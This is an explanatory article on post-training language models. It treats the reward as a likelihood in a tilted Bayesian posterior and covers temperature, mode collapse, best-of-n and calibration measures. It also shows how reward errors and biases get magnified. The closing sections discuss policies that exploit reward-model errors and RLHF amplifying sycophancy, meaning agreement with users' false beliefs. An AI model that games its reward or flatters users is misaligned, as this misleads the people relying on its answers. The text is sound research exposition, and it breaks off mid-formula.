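# Why reward signals must be calibrated when post-training favours high-scoring outputs

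## How does a reward act as a likelihood in post-training?

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns that model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and works through problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three parts. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, preference tuning shifts its answers towards the ones people like better, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check to mark answers right or wrong.

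Preference tuning and training on verifiable rewards work in much the same way. The model produces outputs, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and training raises the probability of the outputs with high rewards. Developers want a high *true reward*, meaning the actual quality or correctness of an output, but training optimises a *proxy reward*, the score that stands in for it. Small errors in the score hardly matter when training optimises the score only weakly, but under strong optimisation they can determine which outputs the finished model produces at all. It is therefore important to consider *calibration*, the match between a score and the average true reward of the outputs that receive it.

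A short formula shows how a difference in score affects probability. It has the form of Bayes' rule, with the model before training as the prior and the reward in place of the likelihood.

### Policies and scores

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. In reinforcement learning terms, this distribution is the model's *policy*, and π(y) is the probability of output y. The *reference policy*, π₀, is the model's policy before the current stage of training. The formulas below leave out the prompt because it stays fixed.

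Some scores come from a *reward model*, which is itself a trained model. People see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each output a single number that predicts such choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, gives the probability that a judge prefers output i to output j as

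P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A Bradley-Terry score of 3 therefore means very little until one knows what the alternatives scored.

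Other scores come from a *verifier*, which passes or fails an output, usually with a reward of 1 or 0. A verifier may be a unit test, a program that checks the final answer against a key, or another language model acting as judge. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) credit exact, rule-based checks with making this kind of training stable and easy to scale. Verifiers and reward models overlap, though. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled "correct" or "incorrect" and output the probability that a new solution is correct.

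The mathematics is the same wherever the score comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) gives one objective for both human-preference rewards and verifiable rewards.

### The objective and its optimum

The simplest way to use a reward is to maximise only its expected value. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for the top. They call this *distribution collapse* and distinguish it from two more familiar problems, bad rewards and poor exploration. The optimal policy would still collapse if the reward were perfect and training sampled every output evenly.

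Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when someone only wants the best translation or summary. They reason that it lets developers measure how uncertain the model is, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The sum runs over all outputs. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number β, the *temperature*, sets the price of moving away: the lower it is, the more strongly reward differences count. (Notation varies. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) both use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a high β there means strong pressure.)

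Fan derives the best policy step by step. Treat the probability of each output as a number one can adjust, on the condition that all the numbers add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must bring no gain, so the derivative of J has to be the same constant λ for every output:

r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = λ

Rearranging gives

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β

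The last term is the same for every output, so all it can do is set the overall scale. Exponentiating both sides and choosing the scale that makes the probabilities add up to 1 gives

π_β(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the *tilted posterior*. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the penalty. Each extra unit of reward adds a fixed amount to the log-probability, which multiplies the probability by a fixed factor.

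The same answer is available without calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets it from the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Solve the formula above for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first part is a constant. The second is zero when π equals π_β and negative otherwise, so the tilted posterior is the only optimum. The argument requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the set of outputs is finite or the rewards have an upper limit. Physicists know the tilted posterior as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

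Actual training runs only approximate this optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* explicitly adopts the tilt as a simplifying assumption because it solves the idealised objective behind the standard methods PPO, which trains against a reward model, and DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs. Fan adds that the algorithms used in practice optimise substitutes for J and need not reach its optimum exactly.

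### Prior, evidence and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true), then normalises the results. Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted posterior π_β as a Bayesian update of the original model on the reward. The reference policy π₀ is the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence through exp(r(y)/β), which acts as the likelihood.

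When r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that output y is inoffensive, exp(r(y)) is exactly a likelihood. At β = 1, the tilted posterior is then the distribution of the model's outputs conditional on their being inoffensive, so an output with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gets nine times the weight of an equally common output with a 10% chance. Korbak and colleagues base their formal derivation on this case.

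Most rewards are not the logarithm of any probability, so Fan uses the term "pseudo-likelihood". The temperature β further weakens the analogy with a likelihood. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, training at β = 0.1 weights each score as if ten independent observers had reported it. With Bradley-Terry scores, for example, a lead of 1 means that a judge prefers the better output with odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the relative probability of the two outputs by the same 2.7, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies it by about 22,000. This increase comes entirely from the choice of β, not from additional evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view so far offers little guidance on such choices.

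They value it most for splitting post-training into two jobs: choosing the target, which is the distribution the model ought to have, and getting a model close to that target. The target need not involve exponentials. For a chatbot that must never swear, one could multiply π₀(y) by 0 if y contains a curse and by 1 if it doesn't, then normalise. Outputs with curses then have zero probability, and all others keep their relative probabilities. One can get close to the target by training the model, or by sampling from the original model and discarding unacceptable outputs until an acceptable one appears.

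Setting the target and training the model to match it can fail independently. If a bad reward defines the target, training that matches the target closely will reproduce the reward's faults. Training can also miss a good target, which is not a fault in the reward. Miscalibration is a fault in the target, so better optimisation cannot repair it.

### Three answers

In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and these rewards are correct.

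At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities gives 0.60, 0.49 and 0.27, which add up to 1.37. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0.44 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.20 for C. The probability of C, the best answer, has doubled, but A, the worst, is still the most likely. At β = 0.1, the factors are 1, 148 and 22,026, and C's probability is 98%.

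| Temperature | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the general rule behind the table. The constant Z cancels when one compares two outputs, so

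log(π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Two outputs are equally probable when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the logarithm of their prior ratio. C is as probable as A at β = 1/log 6, or about 0.56, and as probable as B at β = 0.5/log 3, or about 0.46. Above each value, the output with the higher prior is the more probable of the pair, and below it, the output with the higher reward is.

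As β falls towards zero, outputs that score below the maximum lose their share of the probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* notes that the optimum in this limit is plain reward maximisation among the outputs that the reference model can produce, while at the opposite extreme it is the reference model unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues call β = 0.001 a commonly used value, and at that setting a reward gap of 0.1 between two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable in the target. The size of β matters only relative to the rewards, because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. But when rewards run from 0 to 1, a β of 0.001 puts essentially all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

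If two outputs have the same reward, however, the second term vanishes and their ratio stays the same as under the reference policy, at every β. Such ties are normal with a verifier, since all correct answers score 1. A correct solution that was fifteen times as common as another before training remains fifteen times as common in the target. *SAGE* (2026) starts from the same multiplicative form for rewards of 0 or 1 and finds that it sharpens the modes of the reference policy and suppresses outputs in its low-density regions. So a verifier that treats all correct answers equally can still yield a policy that produces almost exclusively one of them, provided the reference policy already favoured that answer.

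### A sharp target and a mode-seeking approximation

The concentration described so far comes from the target. The way training approaches the target is a second source, and people often conflate the two when they discuss "mode collapse", a model's tendency to produce the same few outputs repeatedly.

Since J can be rearranged as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β), maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the target. This is the *reverse* KL, which has the policy as its first argument. It averages over outputs that the policy produces, so an output that the policy never produces adds nothing to the sum. The *forward* KL, KL(π_β ‖ π), averages over outputs drawn from the target and becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the target contains. Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering.

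The three answers show that omitting one may lower the objective only slightly. At β = 1 the target gives C a probability of 0.20. A policy that never produces C, and splits its probability between A and B in the same ratio as the target, has a reverse KL of −log 0.80, or about 0.22. This lowers the objective by 0.22, even though the forward KL is infinite. The reduction is smaller at lower temperatures, because the objective multiplies the divergence by β. If the target holds two equally good families of answers and β is 0.1, dropping one family altogether lowers the objective by 0.07 units of reward, so a training run that has settled on one family gains very little by finding the other.

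A policy that always answers C is a poor approximation at β = 1, where the target gives C a probability of only a fifth and the reverse KL is 1.6. At β = 0.1, the same policy matches the target almost exactly, with a reverse KL of 0.02. Its outputs are identical in both cases, so no one can tell from them alone whether the policy fits the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target is the main cause of mode collapse. They point out that the textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL assumes a model too rigid to match the target. In a small demonstration, they fitted distributions to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve settled on one peak under reverse KL and spread over both under forward KL, as the textbooks predict. A flexible distribution, with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome, recovered both peaks under both kinds of KL. Large language models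 are probably more like the flexible distribution. If so, perfect optimisation would reproduce the target, which has only one mode when regularisation is weak.

Li and colleagues blame the reverse KL instead. They argue that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rates each output against others sampled for the same prompt, implicitly minimises a reverse KL, reinforces the first good solution it finds, and stops exploring. Yet their derivation takes the temperature to zero, where the target is a point mass on the best output, and that point mass minimises both the forward and the reverse KL. Their proposed training method matches the policy to a finite-temperature target within each group of samples. This softens the target and also changes how training approaches it, so their comparison with GRPO does not show which change is responsible for the results.

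The reverse KL penalty can still help preserve diversity, however. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument concerns policies at the global optimum, whereas real training stops well short of it and samples from the current policy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps declining without a KL term, while including one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that narrow to a few outputs even when several earn the same or nearly the same reward. A tilted posterior would keep outputs with exactly equal rewards in their original probability ratio. Expected reward alone is the same however probability is divided among tied outputs, so training can concentrate probability on whichever of them it happens to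 favour.

Minimising the forward KL directly is hard because it requires samples from the target, which is what the model is being trained to produce. Li and colleagues give the example of finding a route through 20 cities, where normalising the target would mean summing over roughly 10¹⁸ tours. Fan describes sampling from the reference policy instead, weighting each sample by exp(r/β), and training the model to imitate the weighted samples. In principle this is a forward-KL fit to the tilted posterior, but a low β makes the target so sharp that a few samples get nearly all the weight, which in practice leaves the model with too little data.

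### Best-of-n

The simplest way to favour high scores is *best-of-n*, which requires no training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It belongs with the sampling methods that Korbak and colleagues discuss alongside training. Here n acts roughly like 1/β, since a larger n selects more strongly for high scores.

In the three-answer example, best-of-n returns C whenever C is among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With n = 4, it returns A 13% of the time, B 53% and C 34%. Best-of-n needs 37 draws to return C 98% of the time, which is the probability the tilted posterior gives C at β = 0.1.

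Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while the tilted posterior also depends on how far apart they are. If B's true reward were 0.9 instead of 0.5, best-of-n would return each answer as often as before, but the tilted posterior at β = 0.1 would give B 52% and C 48%, because B's larger prior would outweigh its slightly lower reward. Best-of-n also has to generate and score n outputs for every answer it delivers and leaves the model unchanged, while training changes the model once.

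Best-of-n and exponential tilting can still behave alike as the reward model improves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how the gain in "gold" reward, its stand-in for true reward, depends on the number of comparisons available to the reward model. It tested best-of-n first, then exponential tilting, approximating the tilted posterior by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. Under both methods, the gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This gives some reason to think that findings from best-of-n, which takes much less compute to study, carry over to the tilted posterior. However, reweighting a fixed pool of samples leaves out everything that happens while a model trains.

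*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if the reward of every output equals its actual acceptability, tilting towards the reward never lowers the chance that an output meets any given standard of quality. The tilted distribution is then said to *first-order stochastically dominate* the original.

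## What does it mean for a reward to be calibrated?

The dominance theorem in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* assumes a reward that equals the true acceptability of every output. Real rewards rarely come close. Calibration is a weaker requirement because scores only need to be correct on average. If a reward model gives 0.5 to two answers, one right and one wrong, it is calibrated on those two answers even though neither score matches its answer's true acceptability.

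### Three meanings of the word

Researchers use "calibrated" for three different properties, and a reward can have one without the others.

Scores have *preference calibration* if judges prefer the higher-scoring of two outputs as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. For instance, when one output scores 1 point higher than the other, judges should prefer it in 73% of pairs. A single score still doesn't correspond to a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that an application that needs a probability must add a separate step to convert the scores.

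*Correctness calibration* concerns single outputs. As *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes it, about 80% of the responses a reward scores at 0.8 should be correct.

*Calibration to average true reward* extends this to graded quality. If R is the true reward and r the score, it requires

E[R | r = s] = s for every score s

Suppose the true reward R is an essay's mark on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score r is calibrated, essays with a score of 0.8 have an average mark of 0.8, though individual essays may deserve more or less. Correctness calibration is the case where R is either 0 or 1. Plotting E[R | r = s] against s gives the calibration curve, which is the diagonal for a calibrated score. If the curve rises steadily but lies off the diagonal, higher scores still correspond to higher average rewards, but the scores need rescaling to match those averages.

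A reward model can be calibrated to predict preferences or correctness, and the two can conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. A reward model with perfect preference calibration would predict that choice and score the response with the dead link higher. A score with perfect correctness calibration could give two correct answers the same value, even though nearly everyone prefers the clearer one.

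### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* is the usual way to draw a calibration curve from data. It groups outputs into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average score. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

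ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (s − y)², where s is an output's score and y is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 answers. It gives 0.9 to 400 of them, of which 280 (70%) are correct; 0.5 to 300, of which 150 (50%) are correct; and 0.1 to 300, of which 60 (20%) are correct. The gaps between the score and the share of correct answers are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11. Changing the 0.9 scores to 0.7 and the 0.1 scores to 0.2 reduces the ECE to zero. Ignoring the reward model and giving every answer 0.49, the overall share of correct answers, also reduces it to zero.

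| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.226 | 0.72 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.72 |
| 0.49 for every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The constant score is useless as a reward because it ties every output, so the tilted posterior equals the reference policy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned metrics can favour this kind of collapse. The Brier score penalises it, but stays above zero even for calibrated scores such as 0.7, because each answer is either right or wrong.

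A good Brier score does not guarantee a useful reward either. A judge might recognise hard prompts but be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and so give every answer the average success rate for its prompt. Its scores would be calibrated, and its Brier score would be better than a constant prediction's. But training on those scores would not improve the model's answers, because the tilted posterior favours outputs that score higher than others for the same prompt, and here those scores are all equal. A test of whether a reward is useful for training therefore has to compare answers to the same prompt.

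ECE also works for preference calibration, with predicted preference probabilities in place of scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models, includes each pair in both orders, with opposite labels. If the preferred output always came first, the observed rate would be 100% in every bin, and even a perfect model would seem underconfident. The collapse problem remains because a model that gives all outputs the same score still has an ECE of zero. It predicts 50% for every pair, and the observed rate with both orders in the data is exactly 50%. *RewardUQ* therefore measures accuracy separately.

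Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison of two judges shows the problem on real data. One judge was a model that their company, FuturixAI, had trained for general decision-making. The other was the language model it was built on, with judgements taken from its next-token probabilities. After the same correction based on 100 labelled answers, their ECEs were almost equal, at 0.058 and 0.059. But the decision model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the language model, and its Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.222.

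ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bins, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) notes. Overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin can cancel out, and a bin with few outputs hardly affects the total, even if it's the top bin, which strong optimisation selects from.

Calibration also depends on the outputs tested. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's correction to answers to maths problems, where the judge's ECE was 0.048. With the same correction, its ECE was 0.074 on general knowledge questions and 0.142 on code. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE on code to 0.090. A claim that a reward model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts and the model that wrote the answers.

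### Ranking accuracy and the model's own confidence

Applying an increasing function to the scores preserves their ranking but can change their calibration completely. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the sigmoid function σ to the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used Bradley-Terry reward model. The results averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, but only 47% of the answers were correct, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455. A two-parameter conversion fitted to 100 labels reduced the ECE to 0.073. The model's training had determined only the differences between scores, so the original mismatch was not a defect in the model. The conversion would not change which answer best-of-n selects, but it would change the tilted posterior.

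People also use "calibration" for a language model's confidence in its own answers, which Thies and colleagues distinguish from the calibration of reward models. A model that is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence is calibrated as a policy, whatever reward trained it. Training on a calibrated reward doesn't guarantee a calibrated policy. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, have a 90% and a 60% chance of being correct, and receive rewards equal to those chances. At β = 0.1, the tilted posterior gives the better answer 95% of the probability, and at lower temperatures nearly 100%. That answer still has a 90% chance of being correct, so the policy's probabilities overstate it.

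### What would a correct likelihood be?

A reward can be perfectly calibrated and still enter the formula for the tilted posterior in the wrong form. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, work out the right form by first stating what training should achieve. They want the model to produce outputs as the reference policy would, on the condition that the output is good. Bayes' rule gives this distribution:

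π(y | good) = π₀(y) P(good | y) / P(good)

The tilted posterior multiplies π₀(y) by exp(r(y)/β) instead. The two agree if exp(r(y)/β) equals P(good | y), up to a constant factor, which means

r(y) = β log P(good | y)

The β in front cancels the division by β in the exponent, so the target is the same at every temperature. A developer who halves β must also halve the reward to keep the same target.

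Using the probability itself as the reward is more common and gives different weights. If two outputs have a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of being good, Bayes' rule gives a weight ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. With the probabilities as rewards and β = 0.1, the ratio is exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20 to 1.

| Reward at β = 0.1 | Weight of 0.9 against 0.6 | Weight of 0.4 against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β log P (Bayes' rule) | 1.5 | 4 |
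| P | 20 | 20 |
| log P | 58 | about 1,000,000 |

No single temperature would solve this for both pairs. Using the probability as the reward matches Bayes' rule at β = 0.74 for the first pair but at β = 0.22 for the second, because the resulting weighting depends on the difference between two probabilities, while Bayes' rule depends on their ratio.

In the last row, the reward is the logarithm of P(good | y), but its scale stays fixed as β falls, so the weight is P(good | y) to the power 1/β. At β = 1 this is ordinary conditioning. At β = 0.1 it is P(good | y)¹⁰, which again counts one judgement as ten independent ones. Asking the same reward model ten times would not give ten independent judgements, because it would make the same mistakes each time. Wang and colleagues include the exponent in their target to control the strength of the update, not as a consequence of Bayes' rule.

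The problem largely disappears if the verifier never makes mistakes, because P(good | y) is then 1 or 0 and conditioning removes every incorrect output. Using a reward of 1 or 0 at a temperature of β = 0.1 has nearly the same effect, and lowering β further brings the result closer to exact conditioning. Low temperatures therefore suit judgements that are certain, but they are hard to justify when the score is 0.6.

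Conditioning on "good" is arguably the wrong goal. Someone who needs a single answer, and wants it to be right as often as possible, should always take the one with the 90% chance. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, Bayes' rule leads to a correct answer 78% of the time, and the 20-to-1 weighting does so 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that the goal of alignment has no precise definition. Their likelihood is correct for a developer who wants to keep the reference policy's variety among good outputs. A developer who only wants the highest success rate has reason to weight the higher-scoring answer more heavily, but will gain the extra 11 points only if the answers' true chances of being correct differ as much as 0.9 and 0.6 do.

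### From preference scores to a likelihood

The formula requires P(good | y), which a Bradley-Terry model does not provide. If each output in the training data were labelled good or bad, the reward model could learn the log-odds r(y) that an output is good, and log σ(r(y)) would be the required log-probability. But a Bradley-Terry model is trained on pairs of outputs, which determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves those differences unchanged but changes log σ(r(y)).

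Wang and colleagues solve this by choosing a reference output for each prompt and calling an output good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The probability of that is σ(r(y) − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference output's score, so the reward for training becomes

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref)

This *log-sigmoid-centred* transformation is almost linear far below the reference score and almost flat far above it. If two outputs would beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, tilting by raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed reward multiplies it by about 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are roughly 10 billion and 1.1. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart.

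"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" tested the transformation with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses. Two other models judged the results, and both favoured the transformed reward at every distance from the starting model. The policies trained on it were also less prone to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the raw rewards encouraged.

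Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Centring the scores made no difference, as expected, because the subtracted constant cancels. Applying log σ with the reference score fixed at zero did worse than the raw reward. The choice of reference therefore matters a great deal, and the theory does not determine it. The experiments also don't establish why the method helps. The transformation caps the reward, which might make reward errors harder to exploit even if the conditional probabilities were inaccurate, and Wang and colleagues did not test a different cap with the same reference scores. One of their two judges was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of those models' errors.

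The same reasoning shows how to combine several rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and output, the probability that an output is good on both counts is the product of the two probabilities, so the transformed rewards should be added. An output that beats the references with probability 0.9 on each count then gets 1.8 times the weight of one with 0.45 and 0.99. Adding raw scores gives the two equal weight, because a high score on one count makes up for a low one on the other. In the experiments, adding transformed rewards beat weighted sums of raw ones, both in training and in best-of-n. The advantage also appeared close to the starting model, where the policy had little opportunity to exploit reward errors.

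### How well calibrated are reward models?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published an early measurement of calibration in 2022. They grouped held-out pairs of responses by the difference in score and compared the reward model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy predicted by the Bradley-Terry model. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. They concluded that the scores could be trusted as rewards for outputs similar to the training data.

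Their result is about preference calibration, measured against the choices of particular crowdworkers, who agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons. The data excluded pairs for which a worker had chosen the weakest level of preference, so the result covers pairs on which workers had a fairly clear opinion. On comparisons from a separate test, the reward model made a few confident mistakes. In the worst, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Anthropic's researchers had written the "I don't know" answer themselves, while the reward model had learned only from text by language models.

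Thies and colleagues examined newer reward models on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which each prompt has four candidate answers and one is correct. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, to turn the four scores into probabilities of being the best answer. (Their printed formula divides each score by the sum of the four. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so they presumably exponentiated the scores first. If they didn't, the measurements mean little.) Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Good calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that gave each answer a 25% probability would have an ECE of zero but be no more accurate than guessing.

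*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports large improvements in calibration from a different kind of reward model, which assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. On the original RewardBench, an off-the-shelf 32-billion-parameter language model had an ECE of 26.7%. Training it on preferences in the new format reduced this to 10.6%, and adding labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" reduced it to 5.2%. But the comparison doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model, and it measures ECE on the same three quality levels that were used as training labels for the last version. The extra labels also made the model worse at ranking pairs on this benchmark even as they improved its calibration, lowering its accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%.

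Published figures for the judges that train leading models are harder to find. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 give no information on whether the judges' scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists finer handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. Their company builds a competing judge, so they have an interest in pointing out this gap. Whether calibration can be measured also depends on the judge's output. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own answers against a rubric, so one could compare its grades with the true quality of the answers. Kimi K3's judge ranks candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. If it only picks a winner each time, one can measure its accuracy but not its calibration, because it gives no probability to check against the results.

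## How does an error in the reward shift the trained distribution?

A calibrated reward has to be right only on average, so it can still misjudge individual outputs. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, r(y) = R(y) + e(y), where a positive error means that the proxy scores the output too high. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the tilted posterior splits into two parts:

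π_r(y) ∝ (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)) × exp(e(y)/β)

The part in the large brackets is, up to normalisation, π_R, the target distribution for training on the true reward. The error multiplies each output's weight in that distribution by exp(e/β). An error of 0.3 gives a factor of 1.35 at β = 1, about 20 at β = 0.1 and about 10¹³ at β = 0.01. A unit of undeserved reward has the same effect as a unit of deserved reward, so lowering the temperature β magnifies the effect of both.

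The change in probability also depends on how common the output is. Suppose only one output has an error, and that error is +0.3, which multiplies the output's weight by 20. If the correct target gives the output 1%, its share rises to 17%. If the correct target gives it 50%, its share rises to 95%. An error of −0.3 divides the weight by 20, but an underscored output can lose only the share it had, while a rare overscored output can end up with nearly all the probability.

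### Offsets, scales and features

An error that adds the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt does no harm, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which normalisation removes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that such a proxy is numerically miscalibrated yet ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n cannot systematically lower the true reward by using it. The offset can differ between prompts, because each prompt has its own normalising constant. A reward model that scores every answer to hard questions 0.2 too high will have a poor expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions, but the target distribution will be the same as if it had scored them correctly.

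Multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the temperature β by that constant, because the trained distribution depends on the reward only through the ratio r/β. If the proxy doubles every true reward, the average true reward rises, but the policy moves further from the reference policy than the developer intended. The error in scale can also vary between prompts. If the same difference in quality changes the score twice as much for maths as for code, the effective temperature for maths is half that for code, and training concentrates the policy on high-scoring outputs more strongly for maths.

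A bias towards a feature is more serious because it can put a worse output ahead of a better one. Suppose the proxy adds a bonus b to every long answer. The tilt then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(b/β). If 20% of answers would be long under the correct target, a bonus of 0.1 at β = 0.1 raises that to 40%, and a bonus of 0.3 raises it to 83%. The relative probabilities of long answers don't change, so the policy still favours the better of two long answers, but it can favour a long answer over a better short one. If the bonus grows linearly with length, its effect on the odds grows exponentially. At β = 0.01, a bonus of 0.02 per hundred words multiplies the odds of an answer relative to one 500 words shorter by about 22,000.

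*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence of many such biases in current reward models, including towards length, agreement with the user, an answer's position, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. It also cites work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the training data. The paper assumes that each of these features carries some real information about quality. If so, only part of the bonus for each feature is an error. Longer answers, for example, may deserve a somewhat higher score on average.

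The same arithmetic applies when the bias comes from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) compares the ideal policies under two reward models, one trained on judgements affected by a systematic shift in the raters' state and one trained on judgements without that shift. Here, e is the difference between the two models' scores. The paper adds that the change in a real model will also depend on its capacity, the training procedure and how the reward varies across responses, so developers have to measure it.

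A real bias is rarely a fixed bonus. Reward models may score some flattering answers very highly and others poorly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how far any trait spreads. They apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. If a share p of the reference policy's outputs has the trait, training changes that share by

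p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

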